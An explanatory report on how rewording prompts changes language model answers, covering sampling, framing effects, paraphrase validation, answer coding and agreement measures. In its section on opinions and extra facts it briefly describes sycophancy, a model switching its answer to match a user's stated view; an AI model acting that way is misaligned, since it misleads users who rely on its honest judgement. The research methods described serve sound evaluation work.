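# Measuring How Much Phrasing Changes Language Model Answers

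## What does it mean for wording to change a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes text in reply. It may answer a question differently when the question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. It matters because benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to score and rank models, normally include only one wording of each question, as do many tests of a model's moral or political views.

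In this report, an item is one underlying question, however it is worded. A paraphrase is a rewording meant to keep the meaning and favour no answer. A framing is a wording that keeps the facts but may favour one answer, as when a doctor gives the chance of survival rather than the chance of death. An item's phrasing set is all the wordings of it that a study treats as equivalent.

### From prompt to answer

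In an invented test item, a bridge has a limit of 20 tonnes, and a lorry weighs 18 tonnes unloaded and carries 3 tonnes of gravel. The question is whether the loaded lorry is within the limit. The right answer is no, because it weighs 21 tonnes.

A model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the next steps. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. It uses the numbers at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

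The pick is a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the token's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives "No" a probability of 0.60 and "Yes" 0.40. If we run the same prompt a hundred times, about sixty of the answers will be "No". At temperature 0.5 the probability of "No" rises to 0.69. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which here is "No".

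Answers often vary even at temperature 0, which in theory gives the same answer every time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists several causes, including that servers process many users' requests together, so the same prompt can yield different text depending on the other requests, and that providers may change a model without changing its name. One different token early on can change the rest of the reply. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much such computing differences affect token probabilities, and finds that they matter most for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and have little effect on those near 0 or 1. Some models do not let users set the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5 is one, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), which ran it three times on 43 software requirements. Its success rate stayed close to 96% in each run, but the number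 of valid test cases differed between runs for ten of the requirements.

A model's answer can change even when the wording stays the same, especially when the choice is close. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, with nothing altered. The outcome changed on 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had shown no preference between two answers, but on only about 5% of those where its preference was strongest. When someone rewords a prompt once and gets a new answer, the change may likewise come from variation between runs rather than from the wording.

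Suppose rewording the lorry question lowers the probability of "No" from 0.60 to 0.45. Liu and Chu measure prompt sensitivity as the difference between the two log probabilities, here about −0.29. At temperature 0, this shift reverses the answer in every run. For another question, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 is larger (−0.55) but doesn't change the answer at temperature 0. Counting changed answers and measuring changes in probability can therefore rank two questions' sensitivity in opposite orders.

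Liu and Chu also offer an explanation of why equivalent prompts get different probabilities. To a first approximation, the difference is at most the product of how steeply the log probability changes with the model's internal numbers and how far apart the two prompts are in those numbers. In an image classifier they examined, pictures of the same kind mostly moved closer together as the model processed them. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a larger upper bound does not prove a larger difference, the approximation holds only for small distances, and the largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters.

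### What people do with the same questions

Psychologists and pollsters encountered this problem long before language models existed. In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

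| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Lives lost | 22% | 78% |

Support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's account is that people compare each outcome with some starting point, and that most prefer certainty when they stand to gain but will gamble to escape a loss. A shift of this kind, in a stated direction between two framings of the same facts, is a framing effect. (Whether the two versions really are equivalent is in dispute: according to *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, the pattern can grow, vanish or reverse with what each option's description includes.)

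Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing effects into three types. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, where the wording affects a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing in good or bad terms, such as an operation's 90% survival rate or 10% mortality rate, and people usually rate the thing described. Goal framing encourages an action by stating either the benefit of taking it or the loss from not taking it, and researchers measure whether people act or intend to. A score pooled over all three types would mix choices, ratings and intentions.

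Different students read the two versions of the disease problem, so the result shows a difference between groups but not which individuals would have changed their minds. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) addressed this by giving each of 102 people both versions of all three types of framing, a week apart. Researchers testing a language model don't need to wait, because they can open a new conversation for each wording and nothing carries over between conversations.

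Much smaller edits can change answers too. In a 1974 US telephone survey, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some respondents whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should "be allowed to speak". Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked whether that person should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 65.8% with the first wording and 71.7% with the second. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries. They link the difference to how much each culture values freedom. The size of a wording effect thus depends on who is answering as well as on the words, so a figure for one model can't be assumed to hold for another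 that hasn't been tested.

### Four quantities under one name

Studies of language models use "prompt sensitivity" for at least four quantities: how many items get a different answer, how far answers shift in a stated direction, how much a benchmark score changes, and whether the ranking of models changes. Rewording a prompt can easily have a large effect on one of these and little effect on another.

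A benchmark might contain 100 questions like the one about the lorry, with different weights, where the right answer is "yes" for half and "no" for the other half. Two models answer every question in one wording and then in another, and each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated in the same wording. In the first wording, model M gets 70 right, 35 "yes" questions and 35 "no" questions, and model N gets 71. The table shows four possible effects of the second wording on M. In the first three rows, the effect on N is the same; in the last, N loses one right answer.

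| Effect of the second wording on M | Answers changed | Net shift to "no" | Change in score | Order of M and N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 right answers turn wrong and 20 wrong ones right, evenly over "yes" and "no" | 40% | 0 | 0 | Same |
| 20 answers go from "yes" to "no", 10 of them correctly | 20% | 20 points | 0 | Same |
| 20 right answers turn wrong, half of them towards "no" | 20% | 0 | −20 points | Same |
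| 1 wrong answer turns right | 1% | 1 point at most | +1 point | Reversed |

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes. Neither the net shift nor the change in score can exceed the flip rate, so when it is low, both are small. Two models can still swap ranks when the flip rate is low, because their scores may be only one point apart.

Real results resemble the first row. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, using deterministic decoding (in effect, temperature 0). Accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, yet up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the most frequent answer across all wordings differed from the answer to the original wording on 16% of the questions,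 but scoring the most frequent answer instead raised accuracy by half a percentage point.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) counts gains and losses separately. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 48.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. At least one rewording turned a right answer wrong on 45.6% of all problems, and at least one turned a wrong answer right on 42.8%, so the losses and gains nearly cancel. Both percentages are higher than any single rewording would produce, because each problem had about 20 rewordings on average and one changed answer was enough for the problem to count.

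A framing effect can't always be measured as a change in accuracy, because some problems have no correct answer. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave models problems like the one about the disease, where neither option was correct. Every model chose the safe option less often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 points.

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether changes to prompts alter how models rank. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks five times each and tested 34 models. Scores fell, but the order of the models stayed fairly stable. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, report that a single change to the prompts altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

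The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Average accuracy in Lunardi and colleagues' sample ranged from 24%, about chance, to 87%, and only large changes in score would reorder models that far apart. Romanou and colleagues also changed more than the phrasing. Typos and altered spacing lowered their models' scores by 6.5 to 9.4 points in the worst case, whereas paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by 1.2 points or less. Much of the reshuffling may come from this kind of noise, which Lunardi and colleagues did not introduce.

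*AlienBench* (2026) tests models by having them invent alien creatures. For each rewording of its prompt, it reports the average change in the models' scores and, separately, a rank correlation, which is 1 when both wordings put the models in the same order.

### Opinions and extra facts

Some changes to a prompt alter more than its wording. If a model changes its answer to yes when the user writes "I'm sure this lorry is fine, but is it within the limit?", the likely cause is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view. Researchers can test for sycophancy by varying the stated opinion while keeping the question fixed, and for wording effects by rewording the question without stating an opinion. Huang (2026) relies on this distinction in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Some models in the study leaned towards the affirmative verdict on moral dilemmas whichever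 direction the question was phrased in, but Huang does not count this as sycophancy because the prompts stated no user opinion.

It is harder to keep a rewording from adding information. "Remember that the gravel counts towards the weight" doesn't change the right answer, but it does part of the reasoning, so a model that improves after reading it has received help. Romanou and colleagues accept a change as meaning-preserving if it neither alters the correct answer nor removes anything needed to reach it. That rule allows additions, and one of their four categories consists of added personas, emotional phrases and explanations. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, these additions lowered scores by up to 14.8 points on average across six benchmarks, while paraphrases did not lower them. A single average over both categories would describe neither accurately. Even a short paraphrase can add a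 fact. For example, one rewording in *AlienBench* adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

Chandramouli and Gernand deliberately added information by letting the models read cards with further details about each option. In every model, the gap between gain and loss wording was smaller with two cards than with none. But most of the details counted against the gamble, so the cards may have pushed models towards the safe option for reasons unrelated to the framing.

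### The parts of a measure

Thakur and colleagues found that models answered 74.7% of problems correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, averaged over eight models and three benchmarks. The highest comparable figure from Faghih and colleagues is 47%. Both teams counted almost the same thing: items on which at least two wordings led to different results. Their models and benchmarks only partly overlap, which may explain some of the gap, but the rest of their procedures also differed. A reader needs six pieces of information to judge what either number means.

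The measured effect of wording depends partly on the phrasing set, since each extra wording is another chance for answers to disagree. Thakur and colleagues included personas and program-like layouts, while Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that failed an automatic check of its meaning. The result also depends on the coding scheme, the rules that turn a model's free text into a category or number, known as the coded answer. Faghih and colleagues gave unattempted factual questions their own category, while Thakur and colleagues recorded only right and wrong. The formula matters too. Counting a change whenever any two wordings disagree gives a far higher number than counting one only when the most common answer differs from the original answer.

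The baseline is the amount of change to expect anyway, from repeating the same prompt or from harmless rewording. Both teams relied on deterministic settings, which remove most but not all of the variation between repeats, instead of measuring that variation. The sample is the number of items, phrasings and repeats behind the figure. Faghih and colleagues had 152 items for one of their mathematics tests, and Thakur and colleagues had 500 for each benchmark. Finally, the unit of comparison affects how large a change looks. A drop from 95% to 85% and a drop from 55% to 45% are both ten points, but the first divides the odds of a right answer by 3.4 and the second by only 1.5.

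## How are sets of equivalent phrasings written and checked?

A set of phrasings can measure sensitivity to wording only if the phrasings are equivalent. If one wording changes the question slightly, a different answer may be correct, and the score will wrongly count it as sensitivity to wording. To build a set, researchers decide which wordings are allowed, produce candidates, filter out bad ones, ask people to check a sample, and then publish the result.

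### What counts as equivalent

In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) gives examples of why counting shared words is a poor way to recognise paraphrases. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning, while "Avoid procrastination" gives much the same advice with none of the same words. Equivalence sometimes depends on context, as with "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which are equivalent only if the club was a nightclub.

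Romanou and colleagues require that a rewording leave the correct answer unchanged. This rule is easier to apply, but it can let through a rewording that changes the question. In the lorry problem, "Is the loaded lorry under the limit?" and "Is the loaded lorry within the limit?" have the same answer, because the lorry weighs 21 tonnes and the limit is 20. With 2 tonnes of gravel instead of 3, the lorry would weigh exactly 20 tonnes, so it would be within the limit but not under it. A substitution that passes on one item can therefore fail on another. The rule also can't be applied to moral and political questions that have no agreed answer.

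Faghih and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires two questions to be interchangeable, with the same assumptions and constraints, and each to logically follow from the other. This standard doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, so researchers can apply it to opinion questions too.

### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | Lorry example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | "Is the laden truck within the limit?" | A synonym is narrower than the original or replaces a technical term |
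| Syntactic | "The lorry carries 3 tonnes of gravel and weighs 18 tonnes unloaded" | A moved phrase attaches to the wrong thing |
| Typographical | "Is the loadde lorry wihtin the limit?" | The damage reaches a number or a unit |
| Negated | "The loaded lorry is not within the limit, correct?" | The right answer becomes "yes", but people may agree by saying "no, it isn't" |
| Mirrored | "Is the loaded lorry over the limit?" | The right answer becomes "yes", and the wording may hint at trouble |

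Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of lexical and syntactic changes on 23 models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, made the lexical versions by replacing words with synonyms. For the syntactic versions, a grammar parser found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as active to passive, and the same model made the change. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points after lexical changes and 1.6 after syntactic ones. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar.

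Kostić and colleagues' own example gives some reason to doubt that the phrasings are equivalent. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea about human motives, and the lexical version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might hesitate over the new version too. They instructed Llama to preserve specialist terms, but it didn't do so here, and they report no human check of equivalence.

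Other results suggest that lost terminology explains part of the effect. On SQuAD, a reading test, the rewriter had to leave the answer intact in the passage. Lexical and syntactic changes then lowered scores by nearly the same amount, 3.4 and 2.7 points respectively, on a measure based on overlapping words. When Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by only 0.1 points with lexical changes and 0.4 with syntactic ones.

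Adding typos to a question doesn't rephrase it. The software that Romanou and colleagues use gives each word a 50% chance of a typo by default, but leaves equations unchanged. A lower score on such text measures a model's tolerance of noise. The noise can also end up in the answer. In a programming test, models copied oddly split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run even where the logic was sound.

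### Writing and filtering candidates

Tversky and Kahneman could write the two versions of the disease problem by hand, but Lunardi and colleagues had about 53,000 questions to reword, so they used GPT-4o mini to generate 264,761 paraphrases. They instructed it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, because its items are unfinished passages and the model being tested must choose the right continuation.

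Templates give more control, since every item receives the same change. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, combined templates with a model. They started from 226 instructions for a simulated household, such as "put a book in sidetable". Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reworded the object names in two ways and the rest of the sentence in nine. A model checked the results using a separate prompt, and a program then combined the two parts. This produced 11 single changes and 18 combinations, for a total of 29 types of change and 6,554 instructions. The model wrote each object name in four grammatical forms in advance to avoid errors such as "put a apple".

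Some of the nine sentence types work as instructions only if the reader takes them as requests. For example, a model that responds "no" to "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" has answered the literal question but not carried out the instruction.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase whole questions and then filtered the results heavily. They gave the model either a structural tip, such as changing the order of clauses, or a tone, such as polite or casual. The first filter removed paraphrases that were too close to the original. It divided the number of words two versions shared by the length of the shorter version and kept only pairs that scored below 0.8. "Is the loaded truck within the limit?" shares six of its seven words with the lorry question, so it would score 0.86 and be removed. This keeps out trivial edits, but it also means the set can't be used to measure the effect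 of a one-word change. A study that uses paraphrases as a control for framings would need to match the number of edited tokens instead.

GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining candidate had the same meaning as the original. Finally, a smaller model estimated whether each version entails the other and discarded pairs that scored below 0.75 in either direction. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The check needs both directions because, for example, "The lorry weighs 21 tonnes" entails "The lorry weighs more than 20 tonnes", but not the reverse.

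### What human checks found

| Study | Who checked what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, word-level damage | 3 experts, 35 pairs for each of 4 changes on 6 benchmarks | The experts agreed on 89% of judgments |
| Romanou and colleagues, paraphrases | 3 AI experts, on a five-point scale | About 98% of ratings were 4 or 5 |
| Faghih and colleagues | 5 people, about 1,250 pairs | People and the filter agreed on 92.4% to 98.0%, depending on the benchmark |
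| Kim, Song and colleagues | 3 people, 328 pairs | 97.3% were equivalent after a review of split votes |

High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all pairs are good. Two checkers who each approved 95% of pairs at random would still agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for the random checkers and 1 for perfect agreement. For word-level damage, Romanou and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 and 0.83 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, so their experts did much better than chance. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs and found five in which the edit had destroyed something essential, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than". For the paraphrases, where almost every rating was high, they mixed in about 5% of deliberately bad examples.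 This shows that the checkers were paying attention, but it also tends to raise the agreement figure, because most people will reject the same bad examples.

Small error rates add up when a set has many wordings. The lowest figure from Faghih and colleagues, 92.4%, is for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where each question had about eight paraphrases. If the other 7.6% were all faulty and the faults were independent, about 47% of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸). A single bad paraphrase can change the result for an item if the score counts the item as unstable whenever any two wordings disagree.

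Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second judge that also had to approve each paraphrase, which raised agreement with people to about 97.7%. They say their conclusions held, and the results barely changed for weaker models. For GPT-3.5, the answer to the original wording differed from the most common answer on 12.7% of questions with one judge and 12.8% with GPT-5 as the second. For GPT-4.1-mini, however, the figure fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. When a model rarely changes its answer, faulty paraphrases can cause a large share of the changes.

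In the check by Kim, Song and colleagues, the number of problems found depended on the procedure. A majority of the checkers judged 324 of the 328 pairs equivalent, but all three approved only 289. A review of the 39 split votes found eight ambiguous references and one doubtful case, more than twice the four problems caught by majority vote. All nine came from replaced words, such as "love apple" for tomato and "cackleberry" for egg. If the sample was spread evenly over the 29 types, about 113 pairs contained a replaced object name, so the error rate among those was closer to 8% than to the overall 3%. Replacing object names also hurt the agents' performance most. The checkers had a list showing which object each phrase meant, while an agent had to work that out as it explored. The benchmark keeps all nine items to test rare but genuine synonyms.

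Lunardi and colleagues validated their paraphrases using the answers of the models they were testing, without a human check. The number of different answers rose as they added paraphrases, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. They take both results as signs that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, but neither is strong evidence. The number of different answers can't fall as paraphrases are added, even if the new wordings are nonsense, and two equally flawed paraphrases could have the same accuracy. They acknowledge that the paraphrases still need manual checks.

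### Embedding similarity and judge models

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists a and b,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 between original and altered questions, leaving out the paraphrases, and treat it as support for equal meaning.

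A mean similarity of 0.962 across 2,400 pairs is weak evidence that the phrasings in each pair are equivalent. A question with and without "not" has nearly the same words, so the two versions can have high similarity even though their answers are opposite. The mean also hides individual failures, since five pairs that differ in meaning and have a similarity of 0.5 would lower it by only about 0.001. And readers can't tell whether 0.962 is high without knowing how pairs with different meanings score on the same benchmarks.

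Judge models have a different weakness in that they can accept many invalid paraphrases. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) labelled 310 pairs by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts of two judge models. The pairs came from attempts to mislead image models, so they were probably harder than ordinary paraphrases. With a simple instruction, Qwen3-32B accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but 52% of the pairs it accepted were invalid. Judges let through wording such as a riddle-like description of "the sauce" as something "neither the main ingredient nor the garnish".

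A more detailed instruction, a rule about capitals and punctuation, and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.825 together reduced the invalid share to 33%, but the judge then missed 15% of the valid paraphrases. This is a good trade for a phrasing set, since losing a valid paraphrase does little harm, while including an invalid one makes the model look unstable. A third is still far too many, however. Strict filters also leave only cautious rewordings, which may be easier than what real users write, so Faghih and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds.

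### Paraphrases written by models

Even a perfect paraphrase can make a question easier. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may turn awkward questions into standard language, or that the tested model may do better on text written in a model's style. Some of their results are consistent with this. With no worked examples in the prompt, free paraphrasing by GPT-4o raised average accuracy from 43.5% to 46.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and by about 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. But when the prompt included worked examples, paraphrasing lowered the 70B model's average accuracy by about 3 points.

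Little evidence so far suggests that models do better on their own paraphrases. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the paraphrases and was also tested on them. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.3 points, in the middle of the range for all 13 models (3.3 to 6.4). In the study by Kostić and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the synonyms and lost 9.3 points on MMLU, about the same as other large models. GPT-5 lost more from GPT-4o's paraphrases than any other model did, even though OpenAI made both.

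But none of these studies was designed to answer the question. A direct test would have two models each write a set of paraphrases and then answer the questions in both sets. Suppose model A gets 80% on its own paraphrases and 76% on B's, while B gets 70% on A's and 72% on its own. The advantage from a familiar style is (80 − 76) + (72 − 70) = 6 points across the two models, or an average of 3 per model. Researchers would also need paraphrases written by people to find out whether both sets are easier than ordinary language.

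Researchers can make such comparisons only if studies publish every wording, the model and prompt that produced it, the filter settings and the human judgments. Lunardi and colleagues released all their paraphrases and the models' answers, so others can still do the missing checks.

### Named options and added premises

Framings are harder to validate than paraphrases, because each should favour an answer without changing the facts. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) builds a large set of framings from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. Experts first decided the right answer to each case, chose the wrong options and recorded a reason for each option. A language model then used these options and reasons to write candidate questions, which the experts accepted or rejected. Cases with yes/no questions have an average of about 63 each.

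In one legal example, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain and asks exactly whom to name as the defendant. The right category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones.

| Version | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right option, plain | "Is this a courts question?" | Yes |
| Right option, negated | "This is not a courts question, correct?" | No |
| Wrong option, plain | "Is this a consumer question?" | No |
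| Right option, matching premise | The first question, plus "based on the user asking how to file the action" | Yes |
| Right option, misleading premise | The first question, plus "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently" | No |

The questions in the last two rows are about the same category in the same case, but the expected answer changes with the premise. The final question is really whether unhappiness with a shop makes this a courts matter, which is a different question. Since the correct answer must stay the same across a phrasing set, it doesn't belong in a set with the first. The multiple-choice versions avoid this problem by pairing the premise with a neutral question, so the right option is the same whatever the premise is.

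Even so, adding a premise begins an argument, because it presents some of the facts as grounds for one option. Multiple-choice questions with a premise can count as framings if the premise only restates the case, but they aren't paraphrases. A study should report them separately from questions that merely name an option.

The simpler versions have problems too. One negated template has the form "is this not A?", which in everyday English often means "surely this is A", so a sensible reader could answer it either way. The categories also overlap. The benchmark's own definition of "consumer" includes small claims about quality of service, so "yes" to the third question in the table is not obviously wrong. Experts accepted these wordings, but one physician handled all the medical cases and one finance professional all the financial ones, so there is no second opinion to compare in those fields.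 Kim, Bean and colleagues nevertheless treat every inconsistent answer as a failure. Their strictest score credits a case only if the model gets every version right, and no model managed this on the yes/no questions.

### Can equivalent framings carry different information?

In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006) argued that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions. People tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before and half full if it was empty before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from the glass. Likewise, a doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting at a recommendation. On this view, a patient who responds to the hint isn't being irrational.

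A related argument is that the numbers in the disease problem are ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" could mean exactly 200 or at least 200. If it means at least 200, the certain programme is better, because it saves 200 or more while the gamble saves 200 on average. Read the same way, "400 people will die" in the other version means at least 400 deaths, so the gamble is better, with an average of 400. Someone who only wants as many survivors as possible would therefore choose the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second, without being inconsistent.

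David Mandel (2014) tested this in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* The framing effect disappeared when the problem used the word "exactly" and came back when it used "at least". Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) disagree in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*. They taught people the information missing from the options and quizzed them on it, and those who understood the numbers as intended still showed a strong framing effect. The ambiguity is probably one of several causes, along with the mismatched descriptions mentioned earlier.

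Wording can suggest something about the disease even in an experiment, where the researcher chose both versions and neither was meant to carry such information. People answering the question don't know how the wording was chosen. A language model is given one version at a time, also without that background, and may have learned from human writing what a choice of words usually signals. A researcher can reduce the problem by writing "exactly", stating both the deaths and the survivals, and saying that a coin toss decided which came first. If the answers still shift, information inferred from the wording is a less likely explanation.

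Whether a changed answer is an error therefore depends on the item. The lorry weighs 21 tonnes whatever the wording, so an answer that puts it within the limit is an error. The disease problem has no correct answer, and a changed answer there is a framing effect. Researchers can measure this effect, but to call it an error they also have to show that the two wordings gave the model the same relevant information.

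## How should the answers be coded before they are compared?

A model may answer the lorry question with "No", "It's a tonne over" or three paragraphs about axle loads. Researchers must code each reply, for example as "within the limit" or "over the limit", before they can count changed answers. Coding mistakes can look like effects of wording. Suppose a program recognises "No" but not "It's a tonne over". If a casual rewording makes the model reply more casually, the program will record a change even though the model gave the same answer both times.

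### Four routes from text to data

For a multiple-choice question, the quickest method is to have a program look up the probability that the model gives each option's letter as the next token and take the most likely letter as the answer, without using the written reply. This avoids random sampling and detects shifts in probability too small to change the answer. But it is only reliable if the model would start its reply with a letter. If the model is about to write "The answer is B" and puts 97% of the probability on "The", the program is comparing letters that share at most the other 3%, and the most likely of them may not be B.

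Pattern matching searches the written reply for an expected form, such as "yes" or "Option B". It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can fail because of small differences in format. In one test, Huang had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer moral dilemmas with a plus or minus sign, and the model often put a formatting character before the sign. A strict program could read only 12.0% of these answers, while one that removed the formatting could read 97.5%. Ignoring capitalization recovered another 1,809 answers in the same group of tests, mostly French and German words.

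Leaving out the replies that a program can't read can bias the results, because those replies are not a random sample. In one of Huang's model configurations, the share of readable replies ranged from 44% to 78% across versions of the question, and it tended to be higher for dilemmas on which the model leaned strongly one way. Wording has the least effect on those dilemmas, so analyzing only the readable replies would probably understate the effect.

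Human coders work from a codebook, a written set of categories with definitions, examples and rules for doubtful cases. For the lorry question, the rules might be to record the conclusion even if the arithmetic is wrong, and to use the final conclusion if the reply contradicts itself. At least two people should code the same replies independently, ideally without knowing which wording produced each one. People can interpret replies that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive.

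A judge model can code hundreds of thousands of replies using the same kind of codebook, written as a prompt. But its coding may depend on the prompt's wording, so researchers have to test the judge as well as the model they are studying.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two coders for chance. This is most useful when one category is rare, as refusals might be when the coders sort 100 replies into answers and refusals.

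| | Coder 2: answer | Coder 2: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: answer | 86 | 4 |
| Coder 1: refusal | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 92 replies. Each coder labels 90% of the replies as answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. Their agreement is weak on refusals. Of the 14 replies that at least one coder labeled a refusal, both gave that label to only six.

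Kappa in this form works for two coders, and a version called Fleiss' kappa extends it to more. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the codes at random. In the example, Dₒ is 0.08 and Dₑ is 0.18, so alpha is also 0.56. Alpha can handle any number of coders and gaps in the data. On an ordered scale it can also treat a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5.

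Researchers should calculate agreement between coders separately for each wording. Coders might agree well overall but struggle with the replies to one wording, and errors concentrated in those replies could make it look as if the wording changed the model's answers when it didn't.

### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, investigated whether rigid scoring had exaggerated earlier findings of prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for each benchmark. A template is the fixed text placed around every question. Some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and one told the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The questions stayed the same, so the study covers only the rewording of instructions.

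They scored the replies in two ways. The first, a rigid method, compared option probabilities on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. On NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, it counted overlapping words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the expected answer was "50 years". In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched.

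The largest contrast came from Gemma-2, a small open model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With rigid scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Each question had four options, so guessing would achieve 25%. With the judge, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005. Evidently, nearly all the answers under the worst template were correct, but rigid scoring marked most of them wrong.

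Hua and colleagues also calculated how similarly the models ranked under each pair of templates. The table gives the average rank correlation, using the same models for both methods. The last column gives the share of questions on which the answers from all 12 templates received the same verdict, right or wrong, in a human check.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same verdict on all 12 templates |
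|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

The results for MATH suggest that a judge isn't always necessary. There the program extracted the final formula and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the correct one, and this ranked the models as consistently as the judge did. The improvement also appeared in an older model, Llama 2 7B, where the standard deviation fell from 0.14 with rigid scoring to 0.02 with a judge.

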